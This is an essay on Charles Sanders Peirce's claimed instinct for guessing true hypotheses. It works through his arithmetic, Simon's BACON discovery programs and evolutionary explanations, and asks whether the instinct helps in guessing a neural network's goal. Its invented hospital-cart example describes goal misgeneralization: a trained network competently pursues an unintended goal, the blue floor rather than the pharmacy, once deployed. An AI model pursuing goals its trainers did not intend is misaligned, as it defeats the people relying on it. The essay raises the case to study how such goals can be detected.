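# Peirce's guessing instinct, and whether it works on artificial minds

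## What Peirce claimed, and what it means to guess a network's goal

The guessing instinct is a tendency to propose true hypotheses more often than chance would. The American scientist and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) believed that humans have it and that science could not have advanced without it. He thought it helped people guess how physical things work and what goes on in the minds of other creatures. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, do not clearly belong to either category, yet the people who build and study them often have to guess what outcomes they will bring about. Whether the instinct can help these people depends on whether it exists, what it consists of, and how well it works on things other than those that formed it.

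Peirce was a working scientist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he took a degree in chemistry at Harvard and worked from 1859 to 1891 for the United States Coast and Geodetic Survey, where he measured the earth's gravity with pendulums, often of his own design. He also taught logic at Johns Hopkins University from 1879 to 1884. He left about 12,000 printed pages and some 80,000 pages of manuscript. The editors who first collected his work, in the 1930s, often joined passages from very different periods into a single entry, so anyone who wants to know what Peirce believed about guessing has to check when each passage was written.

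### Abduction

Peirce used the term abduction, and also retroduction, for the step in which an inquirer proposes a hypothesis because it would explain a surprising fact. The inquirer then uses the other two kinds of reasoning Peirce recognised: deduction, to work out what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and induction, to check those consequences against experience.

His early account, from 1878, treated abduction as a syllogism turned around. Nubiola (2005), in *Abduction or the logic of surprise*, retells the example. Someone enters a room, finds a handful of white beans on a table, and discovers that one of the bags nearby holds only white beans. He infers that the handful came from that bag. It need not have, since white beans could have come from elsewhere, but the guess is a fair one. By the time of his Harvard lectures in 1903 Peirce had a more general form, which he sets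 out in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903):

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. It gives grounds for suspecting A and for going to the trouble of a test, and nothing beyond that.

Peirce gives an everyday example in *Guessing* (1929), an essay he wrote around 1907 that a literary magazine printed after his death. A visitor enters a large room for the first time and sees a big map on one wall, with three-quarters of a fine fresco copy of a famous Raphael composition showing from behind it. This is odd, because a painter skilled enough to make such a copy would hardly leave out a quarter of it. The visitor supposes at once that the missing quarter is behind the map, which explains the oddness. Six months later, Peirce adds, the same visitor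 may be ready to swear that he saw the whole picture. When people fully accept an explanation, they tend to forget the evidence they drew it from, so the guess comes to feel like something they observed.

Prior knowledge helps with most guesses. Peirce gives the example of guessing why a man acted as he did. If we know nothing about him, any state of belief that would explain his conduct may be as good a guess as any other. If we know that he tends toward extravagant beliefs, we have fewer possibilities to choose from. Peirce describes such a hypothesis as a compound of deduction from what we already know and pure guessing. This matters for any evidence about the instinct, because a person who finds the truth quickly may have a gift for guessing or may have known enough to start with a short list.

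### The claim, and when Peirce made it

Peirce describes the guessing instinct most carefully in his 1903 lectures, in a passage that *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005) quotes at length. He says that humans have an insight into the general elements of nature which is "not strong enough to be oftener right than wrong", but strong enough that its errors do not overwhelmingly outnumber its successes. He calls how often it is right the most wonderful thing in our constitution.

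So a guesser can have the instinct and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a puzzle has a million possible explanations and a person guesses the true one in one attempt out of ten. That person does a hundred thousand times better than someone picking explanations at random. Peirce's claim is that people guess better than chance, so many wrong guesses do not refute it.

In 1901 Peirce wrote only that the mind will light on the correct hypothesis "in a finite number of guesses", which is almost untestable, since anyone who hasn't yet succeeded can be said to need more guesses. In 1903, in a passage that Nubiola quotes, he made a stronger claim, that out of trillions of trillions of possible hypotheses, a physicist comes "pretty nearly" to the right one after a dozen guesses at most. This version could fail a test, though somebody would have to decide how close a guess must be to count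 as "pretty nearly" right.

Twenty years earlier, Peirce had rejected any such idea. In 1883 he wrote that some people suppose the mind is specially adapted to the universe, which makes true theories more likely to occur to us. He objected that if abduction needs this supposition to be valid, it is not a valid form of inference in its own right but a probable deduction from an unstated premise. Paavola points out that the same paper traces all human knowledge back to inborn animal instincts, but Peirce refused to make the validity of an inference depend on them.

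Later he did something close to that. Paavola dates the change to around the turn of the century, although Nubiola quotes a passage from 1891 that already contains the main idea, that the laws of mechanics shaped our minds and so we readily guess what those laws are. Peirce seems to have changed his view because he had come to see abduction as both the only source of new ideas and a very weak kind of reasoning, hardly different from guessing. He needed something to explain its success, and he called it *il lume naturale*, the natural light, a phrase he borrowed from Galileo.

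Paavola accepts that people guess better than chance, but finds Peirce's argument that an instinct explains this "quite weak", since an instinct is only one possible explanation and a rather indefinite one. Peirce himself presented the instinct as a hypothesis in several places.

### Two fields

Peirce tied the instinct to two needs that animals have. They need some grasp of how physical things behave to get food, and some insight into what is going on in their fellows' minds to produce and rear young. *Guessing* describes human beings as remarkably good at the latter. In 1903 Peirce named the two fields physics and "psychics". He made the same division in a lecture manuscript from that year, FromThePage's *MS 475-476 (1903)*, where he wrote that people come with true natural beliefs that "relate in part to forces, in part to the action of minds."

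Peirce's claim needs separate evidence for physics and for minds, because someone might be good at guessing why a beam breaks but poor at guessing why a neighbour is angry, or the reverse. His favourite proof, the success of Galileo and other masters of science, applies only to physics, and he relied mostly on anecdote for minds.

### What kind of thing the instinct is

Peirce never settled what he meant by an instinct for guessing. He gave metaphysical grounds for it (mind and nature are continuous), religious grounds (both come from one creator), and natural grounds. Paavola finds that the natural grounds contain three different ideas, which Peirce treated as descriptions of a single thing.

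One is an inherited adaptation. A newly hatched chick does not search through all possible theories before it thinks of picking something up and eating it, and Peirce saw no reason to deny human beings a similar gift. Strictly, he took an instinct to be an inherited disposition, but he found it hard to tell inheritance from early training and tradition, so he used "instinct" for both. In this broader sense, a physicist's instinct for good guesses could owe as much to upbringing as to ancestry.

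In the 1903 lectures Peirce put more weight on perception, saying that abduction shades into perceptual judgment without any sharp line between them. Drawings such as the Necker cube, which seems to face one way and then the other though its lines don't change, show that seeing already involves some interpretation. A good hypothesis would then arrive much as the sight of a cube does, with the facts falling into a pattern. However, Peirce could not conceive of anyone looking carefully at a thing he himself saw as prominently red and calling it clearly not red, whereas he says elsewhere in the lectures that a person can question or even deny an abductive suggestion.

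In *Guessing*, Peirce adds that guesses can draw on clues the guesser does not notice. He describes how he picked out the man who had stolen his watch but could give no reason for his choice. He concludes that we often draw "strong intimations of truth" from observation without being able to name the circumstances that conveyed them. Paavola takes this to mean that Peirce had reasons for his choice but was not conscious of them. He adds that people are better at picking up such clues when they know the subject well, which makes the instinct look much like what we now call expertise.

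Peirce's readers have long asked how abduction can be both reasoning and instinct, since people reason deliberately and can criticise their reasoning, while an instinct simply acts. Peirce insisted that abduction "nevertheless is logical inference", with a definite logical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that it is hard to see what is logical about inventing a hypothesis. A already appears in the second line of the three-line form above, so whoever uses the form must have thought of A beforehand. Peirce himself says that nobody can conjecture A until its whole content is in that premise. Some interpreters, including Douglas Anderson, hold that Peirce meant abduction to be insight and inference at once. Paavola agrees that he probably did, but thinks this was a mistake and separates the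 two. In his account, abductive inference starts from premises that the reasoner has consciously stated, while abductive instinct moves by association from signs that the reasoner may never have noticed. Both begin with slight clues and end in a mere suggestion, and people solving real problems mix them. The instinct is the part that matters for how often first guesses are true, because it supplies the A which the inference then weighs.

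### Networks and their goals

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. It might turn the brightness of each point in a camera image into a steering command. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic, multiplying numbers by fixed quantities called weights, adding up the results and passing them on. A small network has a few thousand weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

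A network's weights start out random, and its output is useless. During training, the network processes an example, a scoring rule rates the result, and an automatic procedure works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the score. The procedure adjusts every weight accordingly, then repeats with the next example. After many rounds, the network scores well. The engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but they don't set the weights themselves or specify how the network should get its results, and the finished weights are a long list of unlabeled numbers.

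Here, a network's goal means the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about, in new situations as well as familiar ones. The term does not imply desire or awareness. Attributing a goal to a network means predicting what it will do in new situations.

An invented example shows why such predictions are hard. Engineers train a network to steer a cart through simulated hospitals with ten thousand different floor plans, and it earns a point whenever the cart reaches the pharmacy. The person who drew the plans always put the pharmacy at the end of a blue floor. After training, the cart reaches the pharmacy almost every time and avoids beds and trolleys on the way. The network's goal might be to reach the pharmacy, but it might equally be to reach the end of the blue floor. Both goals produce the same routes and the same score on all ten thousand plans, so training could not favour one over the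 other.

Now suppose the cart is used in a hospital where the blue floor leads to the laundry. If it bumps into walls there, it has lost its skill. But if it steers as well as before and stops at the laundry, it has kept its skill and pursued an outcome that its trainers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

There are far more than two candidate goals. Suppose that ten features, including the pharmacy sign and the blue floor, each mark that one room and no other in every training plan. The goal could then be "go to the room that has the sign", "go to the room that has both the sign and the blue floor", or the same with any other combination of features. Ten features give 1,023 combinations, and all of them fit the cart's record perfectly. Peirce's "previous knowledge" corresponds here to knowledge of the scoring rule, which rules out goals that would have scored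 badly but none of these 1,023.

A good test can quickly shorten the list. Suppose a tester moves the blue floor to the laundry and leaves the other nine features where they were. If the cart then drives to the laundry, only one goal on the list remains. But a tester will move the floor only after someone has thought that it might matter. Peirce's three-line form doesn't help with that, since each of the 1,023 goals would make the cart's behaviour a matter of course, so it matters which of them comes to mind early. And an observer who has watched the cart reach the pharmacy a hundred times may feel that he saw it looking for the pharmacy, much as the visitor in Peirce's essay remembered the hidden part of the fresco.

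### The question of transfer

If the guessing instinct brought the right goal to mind early, that would be a case of transfer, because networks did not exist while the instinct was forming. Neither of Peirce's two fields plainly includes them. A network runs on physical machinery, but a feeling for forces and falling bodies reveals little about a list of weights. Its behaviour can look purposeful, as an animal's does, but it shares no ancestors with the observer and has no body to feed or young to rear.

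Whether the instinct should work on networks depends on which of Paavola's readings is right. If it is an adaptation that people inherited for dealing with prey and with one another, there is no particular reason to expect it to work on networks, except where a network resembles an animal or a person. If it is closer to perception, its success depends largely on whether a network's behaviour falls into patterns that people can see. The most hopeful reading is that the instinct relies on unnoticed clues. Someone who spent years among networks might learn to pick these up, as others do among people, provided that the behaviour contains such clues and that the observer sometimes learns whether a guess was right. Peirce left his own explanation of the instinct as a conjecture, to remain one "until exact investigation has tested its sufficiency", and he doubted that anybody would carry out the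 tests in his time.

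## Could chance explain the success of scientific guesses?

Peirce's main reason for believing in a guessing instinct was arithmetical. If a fact has an enormous number of possible explanations and scientists find the true one after a few tries, something other than luck must guide them. Stated exactly, the argument rules out blind luck but provides much weaker support for an instinct.

### Peirce's count

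In *Guessing*, Peirce imagines a "fantastic being" with no sense of which explanations are reasonable. To such a being, any phenomenon might be connected with a million others, including past and future ones, and the details of each might depend on the details of all the rest. A million times a million gives 10¹² hypotheses, a figure Peirce considers "well within bounds". He concludes that no being could find the cause of anything by pure chance. But Galileo and other masters of science found true theories after few wrong guesses, so they cannot have been guessing blindly.

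Peirce had already considered how long testing would take in *The Architecture of Theories* (1891). He estimates that if physicists tried out theories of molecules haphazardly, the world's mathematical physicists would need about half a century to test each one. There may be trillions of possible theories, and only one can be true. If we take a trillion as 10¹² and suppose the true theory turns up halfway down the list, the search takes 25 trillion years, about 1,800 times the present age of the universe.

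Even within physics, Peirce thought the instinct worked well for some objects and poorly for others. In the same essay he argues that the further physics moves from the phenomena that shaped the mind, the less we can expect its laws to seem simple to us. For atoms, he found the presumption in favour of a simple law "very slender". He did not expect instinct to solve the problems of molecular physics, and hoped instead for a "natural history of laws of nature" that would show physicists what kinds of law to expect.

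### Bits of guidance

Suppose there are N hypotheses and exactly one of them, h, is true. On each attempt a guesser proposes h with probability q(h), independently of earlier attempts. Let E be the expected number of guesses needed to propose h. The guesser makes one guess, which fails with probability 1 − q(h) and leaves him where he started. So E = 1 + (1 − q(h))E, which gives E = 1/q(h).

Someone guessing uniformly at random proposes h with probability 1/N, and so needs N guesses on average. The skilled guesser is better by a factor of N·q(h), and the base-2 logarithm of this factor is the number of bits of guidance:

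bits of guidance = log₂(N·q(h))

Each extra bit halves the expected number of guesses. With a trillion hypotheses and success in about 100 guesses, q(h) is 1/100, the factor is 10¹⁰, and the guesser has about 33 bits of guidance. Guessing correctly on the first attempt every time would take about 40 bits. Peirce's boldest claim, that a physicist needs at most a dozen guesses among trillions of trillions of hypotheses, implies at least 76 bits. Real inquirers don't repeat failed guesses, but this changes the result little because it only halves the length of a blind search.

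We can also use these numbers to answer the objection that historians remember lucky guessers and forget the rest. Suppose ten million people each made a hundred blind guesses at the same puzzle. If the puzzle had 10¹² possible answers, the chance that anyone found the right one would be only about one in a thousand. But if it had ten thousand, a great many people would find it, and historians could praise whoever did so first. Luck is therefore a bad explanation only if N really is very large.

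### One guesser in two fields

The same arithmetic shows what success in one field implies about another. Let p(h) be the proportion of a field's problems in which h is the true answer. For each problem, log₂(1/q(h)) measures how long the guesser will take, on a scale where each extra unit doubles the time. Averaged over the field, it splits into two parts:

average of log₂(1/q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy of p, H(p), is the average of log₂(1/p) and measures how varied the field's truths are. The divergence of q from p, D(p‖q), is the average of log₂(p/q) and measures how badly the guesser's habits fit the field. The divergence is zero only when the guesser proposes each hypothesis exactly as often as it is true. The average guidance is log₂N − H(p) − D(p‖q), so it is negative when the fit is poor enough.

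An invented case with eight hypotheses shows the effect:

| Hypothesis | How often the guesser proposes it | How often it is true in mechanics | How often it is true in a new field |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | never |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | never |
| C | 1/8 | 1/8 | never |
| D | 1/16 | 1/16 | never |
| E, F, G and H, each | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/4 |

The entropy is 2 bits in both fields, so the new field is no more varied than mechanics. In mechanics the divergence is zero and the guesser has an average of 1 bit of guidance. In the new field, the guesser proposes each truth once in 64 attempts, while a blind guesser would propose it once in eight. The divergence is 4 bits and the guidance is minus 3 bits, so this guesser takes eight times as long as someone picking at random. If the guesser never proposed H, q(H) would be zero, and the guesser would never solve the problems to which H is the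 answer.

The same result could occur with the hospital cart from the previous section. Suppose an observer readily thinks of "go to the room with the pharmacy sign" but proposes "go to the room with the blue floor" only once in ten thousand guesses. If the blue floor is the cart's real goal, random picks from the 1,023 candidates would find it about ten times faster. So Galileo's success is evidence that human guesses fit mechanics, but it doesn't measure how well they fit networks. People can learn about a new field and change what they tend to propose, but any improvement would then come from the learning.

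### Weak points in the count

The most obvious difficulty is that N, the number of possible hypotheses, depends on how they are counted. Peirce gets his million million by imagining the connections a fantastic being might make. Ten features of the pharmacy gave 1,023 possible goals for the cart, and twenty would give more than a million. An observer who names the right goal in one guess out of five has about 8 bits of guidance on the shorter list and about 18 on the longer one, though her guessing is no better. What counts as a single hypothesis also depends on the vocabulary, a problem the philosopher Nelson Goodman later sharpened with his invented colour word "grue". In 1891 Peirce put the odds of a blindfold search finding the right law "as one to infinity". An infinite list makes the difficulty worse, because nobody can guess uniformly from it, so there is no blind guesser to compare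 anyone with.

Guessers can still be compared with each other despite this objection. If two people guess at the same problem, the difference between their bits of guidance is log₂ of q₁(h)/q₂(h), because N cancels out. An experiment can therefore show that physicists guess better than novices, or that people guess better about falling bodies than about networks, without anyone counting the hypotheses. But this comparison does not measure how far either group beats chance.

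Peirce granted that previous knowledge leaves fewer hypotheses to guess from. Suppose knowledge cuts 10¹² hypotheses to a thousand and the inquirer then needs a hundred guesses. The total is still 33 bits, but 30 of them come from knowledge and only about three from guessing. Peirce could reply that somebody once had to guess that knowledge too, since he believed science was built entirely out of propositions that began as "simple guesses".

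This reply is weaker than it looks, because the guesses did not all have to succeed at once. *Guessing* compares their role in science to that of variation in Darwin's theory, where a long series of tiny changes leads from the simplest organisms to human beings. Peirce refused to believe that either the variations or the guesses were due to chance. But on Darwin's theory the variations need no guidance, because selection keeps the useful ones and later generations build on them. If science keeps its partial successes in the same way, the odds against reaching a whole theory in a single random guess are irrelevant.

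Guessing can take far fewer tries when the guesser learns which parts of a wrong guess are right. Suppose someone has to guess a twelve-digit number. If she hears only "wrong" after each failure, she will need about 500 billion guesses on average, because there are 10¹² possibilities. If she hears which digits are right, she needs at most ten: she guesses all zeros, then all ones, and so on, noting which places each digit fills. Many scientific guesses are also wrong but partly right. Kepler, for example, reached the elliptical orbit of Mars by correcting one failure after another.

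Well-chosen tests can do the same when no guess is nearly right. A yes/no test that splits the remaining hypotheses evenly rules out half of them whatever the result. Since 2⁴⁰ is slightly more than 10¹², forty such tests are enough to reduce a trillion hypotheses to one. Even at Peirce's half a century per test, that takes two thousand years rather than 25 trillion. However, an inquirer can choose such tests only if she has some way to represent all the hypotheses. For the cart, she needs only ten trials, in which she removes one feature of the pharmacy at a time and sees whether the cart still goes there. She then doesn't have to guess among 1,023 goals, but somebody still has to think of the ten features.

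### Discovery as selective search

Herbert Simon, a computer scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, built a rival account of discovery on this kind of feedback. Simon (1973) began *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* by remarking that it was odd for Karl Popper to deny, in a book called *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that discovery had any logic. Simon thought it did, and that its logic was that of ordinary problem solving.

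Simon, Langley and Bradshaw set out the account in detail in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981). They agree with Peirce that proposing candidates at random and then testing them will rarely succeed. Heuristic search does better because it modifies old candidates to make new ones, and uses the results of earlier attempts to choose each modification. A searcher who can also see how a candidate differs from what is wanted can look for a change that removes the difference. Experts often don't need to search, because they recognise the type of problem and know the method for it. Scientists working in unfamiliar areas cannot do this, so they search as novices do, with many stops and wrong turns.

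On this view Galileo needed only general rules for searching and enough knowledge to apply them, not a special gift for mechanics. Simon concluded in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that science can do without a separate theory of discovery. But he disagrees with Peirce less than this suggests. Simon and colleagues concede that their methods are roughly as inefficient as random search when little is known about the problem. A rule that makes search efficient also guides the guesser, and one can still ask where it came from. Simon says it mostly comes from learning. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995) he adds that discoverers also recognise cues, and that only people with expectations can notice a surprise. This is close to Peirce's remark about clues the guesser cannot name, but Simon's account leaves out inheritance.

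Simon's group supported the account with a series of computer programs called BACON. The best-known result is Kepler's third law, which states that D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to complete an orbit. *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (Alai, 2004) lists the rules of the first version. If a quantity is constant, the program reports a law. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it computes their product.

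The first version worked on three imaginary planets at distances 1, 4 and 9, with periods 1, 8 and 27. The rules lead to the law in three steps:

1. D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P, which is 1, 1/2 and 1/3.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these to get D³/P², which is 1, 1 and 1.

The rules don't refer to planets or forces, and people can also find a law without such knowledge. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) reports an experiment in which fourteen people looked for a law in equivalent, unlabeled data. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They didn't know the numbers described planets, so an instinct for how bodies move can hardly have helped them.

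### How much BACON had to find

The program's search was short partly because its designers had made the space small. There are a hundred terms of the form Dᵃ/Pᵇ with whole-number exponents from one to ten. Three of them (D³/P², its square and its cube) are constant, so blind picking would find one after about 33 tries. BACON needed three tries, which means its rules supplied about 3.5 bits of guidance, far less than Peirce's 33 bits. People had narrowed the search more than that before the program ran, by deciding to compare distance with period and to look for a constant built from products and ratios.

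Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, supports this objection with historical evidence. The program's developers admitted that they had "contrived" the three planets to fit the law exactly. A later version used realistic distances, but it replaced periods with angles between each planet and a fixed star, and Kepler's book on the law contains no such table. Kepler had worked on the necessary observations for seventeen years when he thought of the law in March 1618. He rejected it after a faulty calculation and came back to it in May. If finding the law only required applying simple rules to the right two columns, it is hard to see why he took so long. The delay also counts against using Kepler as an example of quick, instinctive guessing.

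Heeffer also points out that a quadratic formula, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5, fits the three imaginary planets perfectly, and he suspects that the designers wrote the rules to find Kepler's law. The example supports this suspicion less than he suggests, because a quadratic has three adjustable numbers and can pass through any three such points, whereas D³/P² could easily have failed to be constant. A fourth planet at distance 16 would distinguish the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) provide better support for the suspicion in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, where they say that they debugged the early versions mainly on data for Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and Snell's law of refraction. Success on those three laws is therefore weak evidence that the rules work in general.

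Joseph Black's law of heat is a fairer test, because the group did not have it in mind when they first built the program. The law gives the final temperature when two liquids mix, and Black found it around 1760 in data that had puzzled others for about thirty years. Bradshaw and colleagues report that BACON, working from similar data, found the law and introduced a new quantity for each liquid, which matches what Black called specific heat. Here too, people had chosen the variables. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) explain in *The Search for Regularity* that the user of the sixth version also supplies the forms of law the program considers. Alai reports that the philosopher Donald Gillies also complained that the programs recovered famous laws but never found a new one.

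The law of refraction shows how much can depend on the choice of terms. The law relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface, and the designers of BACON told its fourth version to examine sines. Kepler had no such instruction in 1604. According to Heeffer, he supposed that some ratio between two lines in his drawing of a bent ray would stay constant, and he tried and refuted eleven versions of this idea. The correct ratio was in the same drawing. Heeffer thinks it likely that Descartes found the law by following up Kepler's drawing and general idea. If so, the general idea ruled out most of the possibilities, and searching a few dozen ratios was then enough to find the law.

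Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, extend this criticism to AI programs of the time in general, using BACON as a leading example. People first have to turn a confusing situation into a few relevant quantities, and a program that starts from quantities its designers selected skips that step. The missing step might be another search, or the result of training, rather than an instinct. But the criticism is compatible with Peirce's idea that hypotheses come to us much as perceptions do. If he was right, the instinct would work by picking out distance and period, or sines, or the colour of a floor, as the things worth comparing.

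## The evolutionary explanation and how far it reaches

Peirce thought people tend to pick out the right things to compare because the human mind developed among bodies that obey the laws of mechanics, and so the ideas in those laws come to it easily. He returned to this explanation over some thirty years and said where he expected it to fail.

### Minds that grew up among moving bodies

An early version appears in Peirce's 1878 essay *The Order of Nature*, later reprinted in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923). Peirce starts with space, which he says nobody sees directly. The retina is made up of nerve endings with gaps between them, and exciting any one of them cannot produce the perception of a surface. The mind therefore has to infer space from the relations among many excitations. A chick does this as soon as it hatches, although Peirce thinks the problem would test the greatest mathematical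 powers. He concludes that the ideas of space and time are inborn, along with at least a rudimentary idea of force.

Natural selection seemed the obvious cause, since an animal needs something like geometry and mechanics to catch its food. But Peirce objected that an animal might have quite different ideas that happen to agree with the true ones in ordinary cases. A frog, for example, could do well by snapping at anything small, dark and moving if most such things in its pond are flies. Peirce answered that animals sooner or later meet novel situations, where those whose ideas still work have an immense advantage, so selection would favour increasingly correct ideas.

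Heading for the pharmacy and heading for the end of the blue floor worked equally well in the hospital cart's training, and a true idea and a convenient substitute may likewise work equally well for life in one pond. A new situation can favour one over the other only if it arises and affects survival. Suppose one hunter had Newton's concepts of motion and another had Einstein's. At ten metres per second the two theories differ by less than one part in 10¹⁵, so both hunters would catch the same prey. Selection could not have favoured Einstein's concepts, though they are more accurate. Peirce admitted that selection did not seem enough to explain the "extraordinary accuracy" with which our conceptions fit nature, and he suspected that some secret remained to be discovered.

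In 1891 Peirce traced how one concept, the straight line, gets from the laws of motion into a physicist's guess. We can easily guess that a body moves in a straight line when no force acts on it, because a straight line seems to us the simplest curve. But Peirce says that no curve is simpler than another in itself. For example, straight lines cross one another in the same pattern as parabolas of the same shape and orientation.

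A little algebra confirms this. Take the lines y = mx + b and add x² to each, which gives the parabolas y = x² + mx + b. Two of the lines meet where

m₁x + b₁ = m₂x + b₂

and the corresponding parabolas meet where

x² + m₁x + b₁ = x² + m₂x + b₂

The x² terms cancel, so the parabolas meet at the same x as the lines. A being that took these parabolas as its basic curves would regard our straight lines as bent.

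According to Peirce, straight lines seem simple to us because a straight line looks like a point when we view it from one end. It looks that way because light travels in straight lines, and light travels that way because of the part straight lines play in dynamics. The same feature of the world therefore makes the law of motion true and makes the idea behind it feel simple. Anyone who prefers ideas that feel simple will tend to guess correctly about motion.

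On this account, people inherit concepts rather than finished laws. Peirce wrote in 1878 that once the concepts were clear enough, finding the exact relations between them took only "a comprehensible degree of genius". This distinction helps explain why people watched things move for thousands of years before anyone stated the law of inertia.

Even the inherited part may need teaching. *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction* (Bellucci and Pietarinen, 2020) quotes a manuscript from about 1907 in which Peirce says that young wrens must learn to fly from their mothers, and young ducks to swim, but that they could not learn unless their minds had "a natural genius" for it. He was wrong about ducklings, which swim without lessons, but an instinct could still be a readiness to learn certain things quickly. In the same manuscript, a chemist who gets a surprising result looks for the cause in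 the vessel and then elsewhere in the laboratory, without wondering whether an old woman across town has been sticking pins into a wax figure.

Peirce's argument is much less developed for the other field, minds. He remarks that animals need some insight into their fellows to rear young, but he offers no other counterpart to the straight line. One possible counterpart is that a parent who can tell whether its young are hungry or frightened will raise more of them, and since parent and young are built alike, the parent's own reactions are a fair guide to theirs. But this would explain successful guesses only about creatures that resemble the guesser.

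### What "simple" means

If Peirce is right about straight lines, simplicity depends on who is judging. He had already applied this idea to gravity in 1878. The force of gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and we call that law simple because multiplying quantities comes easily to us. Peirce asks whether anyone would have discovered the law of the solar system if multiplication had been no easier to think of than raising a quantity to the power of itself. For the numbers 1 to 4, squaring gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, while raising each to its own power gives 1, 4, 27 and 256. Both rules are definite, but few people looking for a law would try the second one early.

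Peirce applied the point to scientific method in *A Neglected Argument for the Reality of God* (1908). Galileo had advised choosing the simpler of two hypotheses, and Peirce had long taken this to mean the logically simpler one, which adds least to what has been observed. He now thought Galileo meant the more "facile and natural" hypothesis, the one instinct suggests. He still gave logical simplicity some value, but ranked it second. On this reading, preferring simple hypotheses is good advice only where the guesser's sense of simplicity fits the subject. A neural network's bias toward simple solutions need not match the human sense of simplicity.

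An idea can come naturally and still be false. Peirce's example in 1878 was the tendency to personify everything, which he called innate, though he thought civilized people soon overcame it for most of the objects around them. The tendency presumably helps us understand other people but misleads us about rivers and storms. Someone who meets a new kind of object cannot tell from how naturally the idea comes whether personifying the object will help.

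### Where simplicity runs out

This is why Peirce expected less help from simplicity the further physics moved from the phenomena that shaped the mind. In 1891 he thought this was already visible within single theories. The old idea that heat is the agitation of tiny particles explained gas pressure very well, as the effect of particles hitting the walls of the container. It also led to Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume. But it did not explain the ratio between a gas's two specific heats, which are the heat needed to warm it by one degree when it is free to expand and when its volume is fixed. Explaining that ratio required further hypotheses, which Peirce saw little reason to think were simple, and he said that physicists were now "quite afloat". Similarly, the idea that light consists of vibrations explained diffraction well but needed complicated additions to explain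 dispersion, the spreading of white light into colours.

Peirce doubted that the laws of mechanics held at all for single atoms, and he thought atoms could probably move in more than three dimensions. The guess about dimensions has not worked out, but his doubt about mechanics was well placed. Physicists could not properly explain the specific heats of gases, his example, until they had quantum theory, whose concepts most people find unnatural.

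Physicists had a working quantum mechanics by the mid-1920s, about 35 years after Peirce's essay. They relied on new experiments and on mathematics that few people find natural. So people can learn about distant subjects despite the limit, but instinct helps them less and they have to rely more on evidence and technique.

Peirce never said how to measure an object's distance from the things that shaped the mind. That distance depends on whether the object follows the same laws as those things, and nobody can be sure of that before investigating it. Size is a poor guide, since planets are far larger than anything our ancestors handled but obey the same mechanics as a thrown stone. Peirce stated the limit only for physics, but the same reasoning applies to minds. If people learned to guess about creatures like themselves, their guesses should be worse for creatures less like them.

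### Three grounds and their bearing on machines

Peirce combined natural, metaphysical and religious grounds for the instinct, but they lead to different expectations about artefacts. Paavola calls the three grounds naturalistic, idealistic and theistic, following a 1986 paper by the philosopher Timothy Shanahan.

The naturalistic reason for trusting our guesses is the argument from animal instincts. It gives no general assurance about machines, because our ancestors did not survive by guessing how machines worked. Instincts about bodies and about minds can still both help with a watch, because its parts obey ordinary mechanics and a person chose each of them for a purpose. Engineers do not choose a neural network's weights one by one, so asking what somebody meant a particular weight to do will usually not help.

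On the idealistic ground, mind and matter are fundamentally the same kind of thing. In the 1891 essay Peirce calls matter "effete mind", meaning mind whose habits have become so fixed that they are physical laws. Human thoughts would resemble nature because both develop in the same way. In 1903 he wrote that nature "fecundates the mind of man" with ideas that grow up to resemble their father, nature.

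There is no obvious reason to limit this ground to natural things, and Peirce once extended it to artificial ones. In a manuscript from about 1906, quoted by Bellucci and Pietarinen, he says that the mind was formed under the influences that developed Nature, "here understood as including all that is artificial", and so tends to think as Nature tends to be. Bellucci and Pietarinen call the argument naturalistic. But a kinship between mind and everything else could justify including artificial things, while natural selection among animals hardly could.

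But if the mind is akin to everything, it is unclear why some truths, such as those about atoms, should be so much harder to guess than others. Peirce also said in 1891 that his idealism should not be accepted until it could explain the three dimensions of space and the laws of motion with mathematical precision. Neither he nor anyone since has managed this.

The theistic ground is the vaguest. Peirce wrote in 1911 that abduction gives hints that come "straight from our dear and adorable Creator". In Shanahan's reconstruction of the argument, God is a rational creator who made human beings in his image, so they can partly grasp the plan he expressed in the laws of nature. That ability would help us understand the laws a machine obeys, but not necessarily what its builders or its training made it do. If the hints come directly from God, they could concern anything, including machines, but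 Peirce gives no way to tell a hint from an ordinary mistake.

Peirce also had a justification for guessing that does not depend on these grounds. In a draft letter of 1905, he called the mind's natural formation "the cause (not the reason)" of abduction's validity. The reason for trusting abduction was "the reason of despair". Bellucci and Pietarinen connect this with his view that no other kind of reasoning adds new ideas to our knowledge, so we must either guess or give up. This argument applies to guesses about networks as much as to guesses about planets, but it gives no reason to expect the right guess to come early.

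### Is it a "just-so" story?

A just-so story explains a trait by imagining why it would have been useful. In *Peirce's Vera Causa of Guessing*, Turrisi (2005) applies the label to the claim, made in discussions of abduction, that good guessing helps survival and poor guessing does not. She adds that a power common to the species would not explain how a particular person guesses correctly within a few tries. Paavola similarly objects that "instinct" can be just a name for a process we don't understand.

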